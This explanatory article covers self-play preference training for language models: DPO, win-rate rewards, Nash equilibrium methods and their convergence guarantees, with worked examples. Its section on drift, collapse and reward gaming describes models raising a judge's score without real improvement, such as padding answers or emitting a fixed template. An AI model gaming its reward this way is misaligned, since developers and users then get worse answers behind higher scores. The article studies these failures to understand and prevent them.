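# Training a language model against its own samples: how the comparison helps and how it fails

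## What it means for a model to compete against its own samples

Preference training adjusts a language model after it has learned to predict text. The developer collects two answers to the same prompt, gets a judgment of which is better, and changes the model's parameters so that the better answer becomes more likely relative to the worse one. In many of these methods, at least one of the answers comes from the model in training or a slightly earlier copy, and the developer trains the model to beat that answer. Researchers often call this self-play, a term from game-playing programs such as AlphaGo Zero, which improved by playing against themselves. The comparison with games is loose because most prompts have no equivalent of the rules of Go to settle which answer is better, so the judgment has to come from another source.

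### A model as a distribution over answers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole answer:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ an answer of $N$ tokens, $y_i$ its $i$-th token, $y_{<i}$ the tokens before it, and $\pi$ the model. If the tokens of a three-token answer have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, the answer has probability $0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.2$. Real answers are hundreds of tokens long and have tiny probabilities, so formulas in this field use logarithms.

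In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. A language model can be viewed as a policy whose actions are answers to a prompt, and one answer drawn from it is a *sample*. Two samples for the same prompt usually differ, which makes it possible to compare the model with itself.

### From two samples to a preference pair

Two answers to one prompt become a *preference pair* once a *judge* marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) treats the judge as an oracle that takes a prompt and two answers and returns a 1 or a 0. The oracle may be a person, a preference model (a network trained on earlier verdicts to predict new ones), or a general language model with written instructions. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), for example, the judge receives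 two records of a programming agent working on the same task. Its instructions are to choose the record that shows better debugging and code editing, and to ignore writing quality.

Judges are noisy, so theorists work with the probability $P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$ that the judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. Averaging this probability over many samples, with $y_1$ drawn from one model and $y_2$ from another, gives the first model's *win rate* against the second. A model's win rate against itself is one half by definition.

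Most methods then assume that each answer has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, its reward, and that the scores determine the odds. The usual form of this assumption is the *Bradley–Terry model*, from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. With $r_1$ and $r_2$ standing for the scores of $y_1$ and $y_2$, it gives

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

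The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. An answer with score 2 beats an answer with score 1 with probability $\sigma(1)$, about 0.73. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same probability, because only the difference between the scores matters. The model also puts all answers in a single ranking, so it cannot represent a judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Wu and colleagues cite old psychological evidence that human choices sometimes form such loops.

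### The KL penalty and the DPO loss

The older way to use these scores has two stages. Developers train a reward model, a network that imitates the judge's verdicts, and then adjust the policy towards answers that this network scores highly. The network is only reliable on text like the text it learned from, and a policy free to go anywhere will find answers that score well for bad reasons. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from a *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before preference training:

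$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}$ means the average over answers drawn from the policy. The second term is the *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the policy and reference distributions agree and grows as they differ more. If the reference splits its probability evenly between two answers and the policy assigns them 90 and 10 per cent, the divergence is about 0.37. $\beta$ sets the penalty per unit of divergence. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety where the policy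 might otherwise settle on a single high-scoring answer.

Their own method, DPO, removes the separate reward model. The policy that maximises the penalised objective has an exact form, in which each answer's reference probability is multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and the results are rescaled to sum to one. Solving that expression for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

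where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling constant. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, which is a sum over every possible answer. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both members of a pair, and it cancels when Bradley–Terry subtracts one reward from the other. This leaves a loss containing only quantities that a computer can evaluate:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big), \qquad \rho(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

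Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with adjustable parameters $\theta$, $y_w$ is the chosen answer (the winner), and $y_l$ is the rejected one (the loser). The log-ratio $\rho(y)$ is positive when the policy gives $y$ more probability than the reference does, and negative when it gives less. Training lowers the average of $L$ over all pairs.

In this example, $\beta = 0.5$, and for one pair of answers the reference policy gives the chosen answer probability 0.10 and the rejected answer 0.20. The policy being trained starts as a copy of the reference. The table compares that starting point with two policies that training might produce.

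| | Chosen | Rejected | All other answers | Log-ratio, chosen | Log-ratio, rejected | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Outcome A | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0.405 |
| Outcome B | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.925 | −0.69 | −2.08 | 0.405 |

Outcome A is the desired one. In outcome B, the chosen answer is half as likely as it was, and most of the probability has gone to answers that no judge compared. The loss is the same in both cases because it depends only on the gap between the log-ratios, which is 1.39 in each. "Chosen" therefore means only that an answer beat one alternative. If both answers are poor, DPO still widens the gap between their log-ratios.

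The size of each update depends on the same gap. Rafailov and colleagues show that the gradient, the direction in which training moves the parameters, raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The same weight scales both changes and shrinks as the policy learns to order the pair correctly. In the example, leaving aside the constant $\beta$, the weight starts at one half and falls to one third in outcomes A and B.

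### Four roles around the policy

Training a model against its own samples involves four roles, the first three in computing the loss and the fourth in checking afterwards whether training worked. The *opponent* is the model, or the sample from it, that the policy's answer has to beat. The *judge* decides whether it did. The *reference policy* is the model from which the KL penalty measures the policy's distance. The *final evaluator* scores the trained policy, and may be a panel of people, an answer key or another model. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses one judge for the training signal and a separate "gold-standard" judge as the final evaluator, which compares the trained policy's answers with those of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

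The model in each role can be more or less closely related to the policy. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) distinguish three possible relationships between a model that writes training data and a model that judges. They can be the same model, one can inherit from the other through fine-tuning or training on its outputs, or they can belong to one family with a common architecture and overlapping training text. These categories also work for the other roles. Saved copies of the policy should have a separate category because repeated training constantly produces them.

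| Role | Same model | Earlier version | Relative | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | The current policy writes both answers | A saved copy writes the answer to beat | A sibling from the same family writes it | A person or an unrelated network writes it |
| Judge | The policy, given a judging prompt, ranks its own samples | A frozen copy ranks them while the policy moves on | A sibling ranks them, probably with some of the same biases | A person or an unrelated model ranks them |
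| Reference policy | The developer resets it to the current policy every round, so the penalty limits each round's movement but not the total | The model from before preference training stays fixed throughout | A stand-in replaces an original that the developer does not have | Possible but unusual; it pulls the policy towards another model's habits |
| Final evaluator | The policy grades itself | A saved copy grades it | A sibling grades it | People, an answer key or an unrelated model grade it |

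Actual methods mix the columns. In the basic DPO recipe, both answers come from the reference policy, people label them, and the reference then stays fixed. SPIN, which Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) describe in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, takes its losing answers from the previous version of the policy and always treats human text as the winner. Wu and colleagues have the policy write all the answers and use PairRM, a separate preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, to judge them. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, the policy judges its own work, and every ten training steps an outside model, Kimi K2.5, judges 200 of the same comparisons so that the researchers can measure agreement. Part of the training data for the open model OLMo 3 is at the other extreme. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive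 Preference Optimization* (2026) describes 125,000 pairs for which GPT-4.1 picked the winning and losing models from a pool of 23 open models.

It is easy to run these roles together, because at the start of training the policy, the opponent and the reference are often literally the same file. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, treats the source of the answers and the source of the verdicts as separate design decisions. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, likewise separate the distribution that supplies the answers from the reference policy, and study what happens when the trained model feeds back into both. (Their $\beta$ is the inverse of the one in DPO, so a large value there means a weak penalty.)

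An *anchor* is any part of the loop that does not change with the model, such as human text, an answer key or a frozen reference policy. The central distinction in Chen, Wang and Qu's survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) is between systems that improve against a fixed external evaluator, which is an anchor, and systems that also change the criteria by which they count as improved. The survey uses "verifier" only for an evaluator with a guarantee of soundness, such as a program that checks formal proofs. A person, a preference model or a prompted language model offers no such guarantee, even when it never changes.

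### Why developers use the model's own samples

The simplest reason to train a model on its own samples is that it saves the cost of having people write answers. The example script in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for an open-source training library, needs little more than a model, a set of prompts and a ready-made judge. But generating fresh answers takes computing time, and the judge has to evaluate every new batch. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) calls the generation overhead a major bottleneck and argues that answers from elsewhere sometimes work better. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a compromise: the developer generates one large batch from the model before training starts and mixes it with existing data.

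A model's own samples also contain its current mistakes. A rejected answer from another network might contain a blunder that the policy would make only once in a billion attempts, and users wouldn't notice if training reduced that to once in ten billion. A preference pair is more useful when it targets a blunder that appears in one of every five samples. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) describes the general mismatch, in which the policy trains on answers from the reference model but, once deployed, generates answers from its own distribution, which may have moved far from the reference model's.

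The remedy is to draw *on-policy* samples, which come from the current version of the model, and to keep drawing them as it changes. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta did this over six rounds of post-training, collecting new preference annotations in each round and using only the latest batches for DPO. Even when the samples are new, the reward model that scores them may be out of date. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) note in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that methods that sample constantly from the policy still usually rely on a reward model trained on older comparisons.

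A model can already produce the answers it samples, so making them more likely doesn't require an ability it lacks. An expert's proof may rely on steps the model cannot yet reproduce, and imitating it may teach the model little more than what the proof looks like. Relying on the model's own samples also limits training, because when all of them are wrong, the judge can only pick the least bad one.

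### Drift, collapse and reward gaming

*Drift* is change that builds up over repeated rounds of training without being checked against a fixed standard. A model that judges its own samples and resets its reference policy every round might become slightly more flattering each time, without ever changing enough in one round to trigger the penalty for moving away from the reference.

*Collapse* can mean a loss of variety, where the policy gives nearly the same answer each time. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) cites a case in which reasoning models trained on their own consensus learned to ignore the prompt and emit a fixed template. *Collapse* can also mean a loss of the training signal. If both samples in a pair are identical, the upward and downward pushes of DPO cancel exactly and the model learns nothing from them. "Model collapse" is a narrower term, which *Self-Improvement of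 Large Language Models* (2026) uses for generative models that train on the output of earlier generations and progressively forget the original data.

*Reward gaming*, which most papers call reward hacking, means raising the judge's score without improving what the judge is meant to measure. For example, if a judge favours long answers, a policy can raise its score by padding its answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires true quality to fall while the measured reward rises.

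These failures can overlap. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) constructs a chain of updates in which every step raises the score an automatic gate can measure but lowers the true score. The gate accepts each update, so the model gets worse every round.

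## Theory of improvement: why beating one's own samples can raise quality

In self-play training, a model generates candidate answers, and training makes the ones a judge rates as better more common. The next round starts from this improved set of samples, so an answer has to be better than before to win. Theorists have expressed this process as an exact update rule and studied where repeated updates lead.

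### The win-rate reward

Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, define an answer's reward as its expected win rate against samples from the current policy $\pi_t$, where $t$ counts the rounds:

$$r_t(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_t(\cdot \mid x)}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big]$$

A Bradley–Terry score belongs to the answer alone. This reward also depends on the opposition, so the same answer earns less as the policy improves. The next policy maximises its win rate against the current one, minus a KL penalty for moving away from it:

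$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; P(\pi \succ \pi_t) - \eta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t)$$

This is the penalised objective behind DPO, with the current policy as the reference and $\eta$ in place of $\beta$. It has the same kind of exact solution:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_t(y \mid x)\, e^{r_t(x,y)/\eta}}{Z_t(x)}$$

where $Z_t(x)$ is again the rescaling constant. A small $\eta$ means a large step. (Some papers multiply by $\eta$ instead of dividing. Wu and colleagues, whose method SPPO approximates this update, are among them.) The rule is much older than language models. Game theorists call it multiplicative weights or Hedge, and it is a special case of an optimisation method called mirror descent.

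Suppose a model has three possible answers to a prompt, A, B and C, and initially gives each a third of the time. The judge prefers A to B with probability 0.7, A to C with probability 0.8, and B to C with probability 0.6. A's reward is the average of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, where the 0.5 is for the third of comparisons that pair A with itself and count as ties. With $\eta = 0.5$, the update is as follows.

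| Answer | Start | Reward | $e^{r/\eta}$ | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.667 | 3.79 | 0.451 | 0.844 | 0.980 |
| B | 0.333 | 0.467 | 2.54 | 0.302 | 0.114 | 0.018 |
| C | 0.333 | 0.367 | 2.08 | 0.247 | 0.042 | 0.002 |

After one round, the new policy's win rate against the old one is $0.451 \times 0.667 + 0.302 \times 0.467 + 0.247 \times 0.367$, or about 53 per cent.

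An exact update can never lose to the policy it started from, and the proof is short. Leaving the policy unchanged would give the objective a value of one half, because a policy ties with itself and is at no distance from itself. The maximiser must do at least as well, so

$$P(\pi_{t+1} \succ \pi_t) \ge \tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1} \,\|\, \pi_t)$$

In the example, the divergence is about 0.032, which guarantees a win rate of at least 51.6 per cent; the actual win rate is 53.2 per cent. For small steps, the win rate exceeds one half by roughly the variance of the rewards divided by $\eta$, which is 0.031 here. If all of a policy's answers tie, the variance is zero and the update changes nothing, whether the answers are excellent or terrible.

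The rule multiplies each answer's probability, so an answer with probability zero stays at zero, but a rare answer can spread quickly. For example, an answer might appear once in a thousand samples and beat each of the others 90 per cent of the time, with the others evenly matched. With $\eta = 0.5$, its odds more than double every round, and it makes up over half of the policy's output after nine rounds. That calculation assumes the developer knows every answer's reward. In practice, the judge can only reward an answer that is sampled, and with five samples per prompt this one would appear for about one prompt in 200.

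### Why the score against oneself stays at one half

A policy's win rate against itself is one half for any policy and any judge that treats the two answers symmetrically. Written out for one prompt, it is

$$P(\pi \succ \pi) = \sum_{y,\,y'} \pi(y)\,\pi(y')\,P(y \succ y')$$

Swapping the labels $y$ and $y'$ leaves the sum unchanged. Since $P(y \succ y')$ and $P(y' \succ y)$ add up to one, the sum and its relabelled copy also add up to one, so each must be one half. A judge that favours the first answer it reads breaks this symmetry, but averaging its verdicts over both orders restores it.

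The average win-rate reward of fresh samples therefore stays at 0.5 throughout training, apart from sampling noise, whether the policy is improving or getting worse. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) compared several models on a summarisation task, with Google's PaLM 2 Large as the judge. Their starting model and a version trained by conventional reinforcement learning both scored 0.500 against themselves, although PaLM 2 preferred the trained version's summaries to the starting model's 99 per cent of the time. Training can still work because individual answers score above or below 0.5, and the update depends on those differences. Munos and colleagues also subtract 0.5 from each verdict, which makes the update less noisy without changing its average.

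The score against the previous round is only slightly more informative. In the three-answer example, the policy beats its predecessor 53.2 per cent of the time in the first round and 50.2 per cent in the tenth. By the tenth round it is almost as good as it can be, but a policy that had barely changed from its starting point could also score 50.2. The win rate against a fixed opponent distinguishes the two cases. Against the original uniform policy, it rises from 53 per cent after one round to 66 after ten, and the maximum for any policy is 66.7.

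Theorists usually measure progress by the *duality gap*, which is the strongest possible opponent's win rate against the policy minus the policy's win rate against that opponent. The gap is zero when no opponent can beat the policy more than half the time. In the example, it falls from 0.33 at the start to 0.27 after one round and 0.009 after ten. Nobody can compute it exactly for a language model, because that would require finding the strongest possible opponent.

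### Cyclic preferences and the Nash equilibrium policy

The example has a clear best answer, and a judge's preferences need not. Munos and colleagues describe a population with three groups of equal size. One group prefers answer 2 to answer 1, another prefers 1 to 3, and the last prefers 3 to 2. Each group is indifferent about every other pair. A randomly chosen person then prefers 2 to 1, 1 to 3 and 3 to 2, each with probability two thirds. The population's preferences form a loop even though no group's do. (Researchers have long disputed whether individuals have cyclic preferences, but the argument doesn't depend on it.)

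With a judge like this, beating the previous version is little evidence of improvement. A developer could move from a policy that always gives answer 1 to one that always gives answer 2, then to answer 3, and be back at answer 1 after three rounds. Each new policy would beat the last by two to one.

The usual target is a *Nash equilibrium policy*, which no other policy beats more than half the time:

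$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

The inner minimum picks the opponent that does best against $\pi$, and the outer maximum picks the policy that does best in that worst case. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a policy exists if policies may choose at random. In the cyclic example, this policy gives each of the three answers a third of the time. The idea has also been studied in social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences, under the names *minimax winner* and *von Neumann winner*.

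Small changes in the population show how the equilibrium differs from maximising a reward. Suppose the group that prefers answer 2 to answer 1 shrinks to 30 per cent and the other two grow to 35 per cent each. A Bradley–Terry reward model then scores answer 1 slightly above the rest, so a policy that maximises the reward always gives answer 1, even though 65 per cent of people would choose answer 2 over it. If the first group instead grows to 36 per cent, that policy always gives answer 2. Between these two cases, the equilibrium probabilities change only from 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30 to 0.32, 0.32 and 0.36.

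Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reward-based training and DPO can both miss the minimax winner. Their proof uses a game like this one, in which the winner gives two answers equal weight and the third slightly less. A reward function can put one answer first, tie two of them or tie all three, and none of these produces the required mixture. They also list reasons to want the minimax winner. If two populations have the same minimax winner, merging them doesn't change it. If a single reward explains every preference, the minimax winner is the policy that maximises that reward. In the example with A, B and C, that policy always gives A.

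A mixture is easier to justify for matters of taste than for matters of fact. If people disagree about whether a reply should be brief or detailed, varying the style gives each group what it wants some of the time, but if they disagree about a date, the equilibrium policy might give the wrong date in some of its answers.

### Guarantees for the average of all rounds

Earlier algorithms searched for the equilibrium by training two policies against each other, which takes twice the memory and is often unstable. Swamy and colleagues prove that a single policy playing against itself can find it. Their algorithm, SPO, can use any *no-regret* learning rule. Regret is how many more wins the best fixed policy would have had against the same sequence of opponents, and a rule is no-regret if regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds $T$. The exponential update is no-regret when $\eta$ suits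 the planned number of rounds.

The one-half identity leads almost directly to the result. For any fixed policy $\pi$, the definition of regret gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} P(\pi \succ \pi_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} P(\pi_t \succ \pi_t) \le \mathrm{Reg}(T)$$

Every term in the second sum is one half. Dividing by $T$ leaves

$$P(\pi \succ \bar\pi) \le \tfrac{1}{2} + \frac{\mathrm{Reg}(T)}{T}$$

where $\bar\pi$ is a mixture that picks one of the $T$ policies at random each time it answers a prompt. As the number of rounds grows, the last term shrinks to zero, so no opponent can beat the mixture by more than a vanishing margin. Theorists call this *average-iterate convergence*, an iterate being the policy after one round.

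Convergence can be slow. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, with the exponential update, the mixture's duality gap after $T$ rounds is at most $4\sqrt{D}/\sqrt{T}$, where $D$ is the largest possible KL divergence from the starting policy. With three equally likely answers, $D$ is about 1.1, and bringing the bound below 0.1 takes roughly 1,760 rounds. Language models have vastly more possible answers, and developers typically run three to six large rounds. But the bound describes the worst case. Swamy and colleagues show that the error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/T$ when one policy beats all others by a clear margin. In the three-answer example, ten rounds were plenty.

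Direct Nash Optimization puts the same update in a form that a neural network can learn. It draws two answers, calculates how much their win-rate rewards differ, and trains the policy so that $\eta$ times the difference between their log-ratios matches the difference in rewards. The constant $Z_t(x)$ cancels, as it does in DPO. For answers A and B in the first round, the rewards differ by 0.2, so the log-ratios should differ by 0.4, as they do in the table.

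As Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Rosset and colleagues prove that when this method's updates are exact, each policy beats the previous one by at least the margin given earlier, and the mixture of policies from all rounds converges to the equilibrium. A further theorem limits how much a policy learned from finite data can differ from the exact update. The improvement is relative to the previous policy, under the given judge and mix of prompts. Tsai and colleagues point out that it does not mean benchmark scores rise in every round, or that the model ever overtakes a fixed teacher.

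A mixture is awkward to deploy. A model with eight billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a hundred saved versions would need about 1.6 terabytes. Developers release a single version, which the theorem doesn't cover. The practical version of SPO returns the checkpoint that does best on validation data, and the practical version of Direct Nash Optimization also selects a single checkpoint.

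The difference matters most when preferences are cyclic, because the policy can keep circling the equilibrium without settling. Swamy and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot under a judge that always preferred positions slightly further round a circle. Over the course of training the robot swept out full circles, which matched the equilibrium on average.

### Making the last policy converge

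*Last-iterate convergence* means that the current policy itself approaches the equilibrium, so the developer can discard the earlier ones. Munos and colleagues get there by adding an anchor. In their version of the game, each player pays a KL penalty, with weight $\tau$, for moving away from a fixed reference policy $\mu$. This penalised game has exactly one equilibrium. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, then replaces the current policy in the exponential update with a blend of the current policy and the reference:

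$$\tilde\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-s_t\tau}\, \mu(y)^{s_t\tau}, \qquad \pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \tilde\pi_t(y)\, e^{s_t P(y \succ \tilde\pi_t)}$$

The symbol $\propto$ means "proportional to", and $s_t$ is the step size, which corresponds to $1/\eta$. The blend is both the opponent and the starting point for the update. Suppose the policy gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the reference gives them 0.5 each. If the reference has a weight of one quarter, the blended probabilities are about 0.84 and 0.16. This steady pull towards the fixed reference damps the circling. With a suitable schedule of step sizes, Munos and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the last policy is at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$. At $\tau = 0.1$, the bound falls below 0.1 after about 8,000 rounds.

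In a summarisation experiment by Munos and colleagues, PaLM 2 compared summaries from models trained against different opponents. It preferred the model trained against a blend with one eighth of the weight on the starting model to the pure self-play model 59 per cent of the time. The model trained only to beat the fixed starting model won just 21 per cent of comparisons with the self-play model. Even against the starting model, it won 94 per cent of comparisons, slightly fewer than the self-play model's 98 per cent. Munos and colleagues did not tune each method separately and warn against reading the results as a ranking.

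The drawback of the anchor is that it changes the equilibrium. In the three-answer game, with a uniform reference and $\tau = 0.5$, the equilibrium gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.451, 0.302 and 0.247. The unpenalised update reaches these probabilities after one round, but the penalised version never gets past them. With $\tau = 0.1$, the penalised version stops at the probabilities the unpenalised update reaches after five rounds.

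*Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method, MPO, that aims for last-iterate convergence to the original game's equilibrium. MPO adds a penalty that pulls the policy towards a reference policy, called the magnet. While the magnet stays fixed, the policy's distance from the penalised equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor at every step. MPO then moves the magnet to the current policy and repeats the process. Each penalised equilibrium is closer to the original equilibrium than the last, and the sequence converges to it. In practice nobody knows when the policy has reached the penalised equilibrium, so MPO moves the magnet after a preset number of steps.

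Other methods are designed to anticipate the opponent. The plain update responds to the last round's policy, which is already out of date by the time the new one appears. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, ONPO, is "optimistic" because it uses the latest rewards as a forecast of the next ones and takes an extra step based on that forecast. This improves the bound from $1/\sqrt{T}$ to $1/T$, and in the three-answer case cuts the number of rounds from about 1,760 to a little over 40. The guarantee still applies only to the mixture, although ONPO outputs its last policy.

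Results for the last policy of optimistic methods depend heavily on the game. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* that the last policy approaches the original equilibrium at a geometric rate after an initial phase, provided that some equilibrium gives every answer a positive probability. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) cites a proof that, without such conditions, the last policy can converge arbitrarily slowly even while the average policy converges quickly. The positive-probability condition is hard to satisfy for ordinary text, because most possible strings of tokens are nonsense, and nonsense that loses to every sensible answer has probability zero at equilibrium.

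*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) combines a penalty with a trial step. The algorithm makes a provisional update, measures win rates against the provisional policy, and uses them to update the original policy. The paper also analyses noisy verdicts, which most of the other proofs leave out. Noise doesn't slow EGPO's convergence, but it leaves a permanent error, which quadruples if the penalty's weight is halved at a fixed step size.

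| Method | Change to the exponential update | Policy that converges | Equilibrium it approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPO | None in its basic form | Mixture of all rounds | Original game |
| Direct Nash Optimization | Learns it by matching differences in win rate | Mixture of all rounds | Original game |
| ONPO | Adds a forecast of the next rewards | Mixture of all rounds | Original game |
| Nash-MD | Blends the opponent with a fixed reference | Last policy | Penalised game |
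| RSPO | Adds a choice of penalties towards a fixed reference | Last policy | Penalised game |
| MPO | Adds a pull towards a reference that moves periodically | Last policy | Original game |
| EGPO | Adds a penalty and a trial step | Last policy | Penalised game quickly, original game more slowly |

*RSPO* and *MPO* differ on which equilibrium to aim for. Wang and colleagues, in *MPO*, regard the penalised equilibrium as a distortion of what people prefer. Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, give the usual reason for a KL penalty, which is that the judge is unreliable on answers unlike those it learned from, so a policy that reaches the original equilibrium has also fitted the judge's mistakes. Both groups have supporting experiments. Wang and colleagues found that MPO did worse when they kept the reference fixed throughout. Tang and colleagues added penalties to SPPO that keep the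 policy close to a fixed reference, with a small preference model as the judge, and raised a Mistral 7B model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 28.5 to 35.4 per cent. The base models, judges and penalties all differ, so these results don't settle which equilibrium is better. The theory suggests that the right penalty strength depends on how reliable the judge is.

### What the guarantees assume

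All of these results measure improvement by the judge's own preferences, so every theorem would still hold if the judge had every preference backwards. In the three-answer example, the same update would then produce probabilities of 0.23, 0.35 and 0.42 for A, B and C. The new policy would beat the old one 53 per cent of the time according to the reversed judge, but lose to it 53 per cent of the time according to the original judge.

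Real judges are rarely that bad, but a model can still win more comparisons without getting better at a task. Over three rounds of safety training with MPO, a small Gemma model's win rate against its starting point, as judged by GPT-4o, rose from 52 to 80 per cent, and some of the remaining comparisons were ties. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model for general ability over four rounds. Its average score on a set of difficult benchmarks rose from 33.2 to 34.0, but its score on one of them, a test of multi-step reasoning, fell from 42.3 to 40.9.

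The proofs also assume exact updates. Most treat the probability of each answer to each prompt as a separate number that the algorithm can set freely. A neural network has shared parameters, so raising one answer's probability also changes others, and the network may be unable to match the exact target. Many methods define each new policy as the solution to an optimisation problem, which developers solve only approximately, with a limited number of training steps. Zhou and colleagues warn that the resulting errors accumulate from round to round. Tsai and colleagues conclude that the theoretical guarantees do not apply to the practical version of Direct Nash Optimization, because it relies on finite samples, numerical ratings and a filter that discards close comparisons.

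In *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) calculate how much an imperfect judge can worsen the result. Without changing the model's parameters, they draw $N$ answers to a prompt, have the judge compare every pair, and compute an equilibrium over those answers. The duality gap under people's true preferences is then at most $3\varepsilon C$, where $\varepsilon$ is the judge's typical error on pairs of the model's own answers and $C$, a measure of *coverage*, is one divided by the probability of the model's rarest possible answer. If the error is 0.01 and the rarest answer has probability 0.1, the bound is 0.3, which means that the strongest opponent could win up to 65 per cent of comparisons. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor in the worst case. For free-form text, the rarest answer has a minute probability,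 so the bound exceeds one and guarantees nothing.

The second algorithm runs self-play over the same $N$ answers and uses the average of all rounds, as the theory requires. This is practical because each round produces only a list of $N$ probabilities, which takes almost no memory or computation to store and average. But the procedure has to be repeated for every prompt, and it does not train the model.

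## Theory of failure: when the loop oscillates or narrows

The convergence proofs for self-play specify how the opponent and the reference policy change from round to round. Developers often make these choices for other reasons, such as refreshing the reference because a better checkpoint is available, or reusing old answers because generating new ones takes computing time. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen and colleagues calculate the effect of such choices over many rounds with an unchanging judge. If the judge's preferences form a loop, the policy can cycle indefinitely. If they are consistent, it can narrow until it gives almost the same answer every time.

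### Reference, samples and step size

Their model describes repeated rounds of Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that scores an answer by its probability of winning instead of by a Bradley–Terry reward. In each round the developer trains to the exact solution, which then feeds into the next round:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{\alpha}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1-\alpha}\, e^{\beta P(y \succ \mu_t)}, \qquad \mu_t = \lambda \pi_t + (1-\lambda)\pi_0$$

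The product of the first two factors is the round's reference policy, and $\alpha$ sets how closely it follows the current model. The reference is a fixed policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ at $\alpha = 0$ and the current policy, updated every round, at $\alpha = 1$. Values in between blend the two, as in Nash-MD.

$P(y \succ \mu_t)$ is the win rate of answer $y$ against answers drawn from the mixture $\mu_t$. A share $\lambda$ of the mixture comes from the current policy and the rest from a fixed source $\pi_0$, such as an older model. The setting $\beta$ controls how aggressive the update is and corresponds to $1/\eta$ in Direct Nash Optimization. When $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are both 1, the rule is the exponential update from that method.

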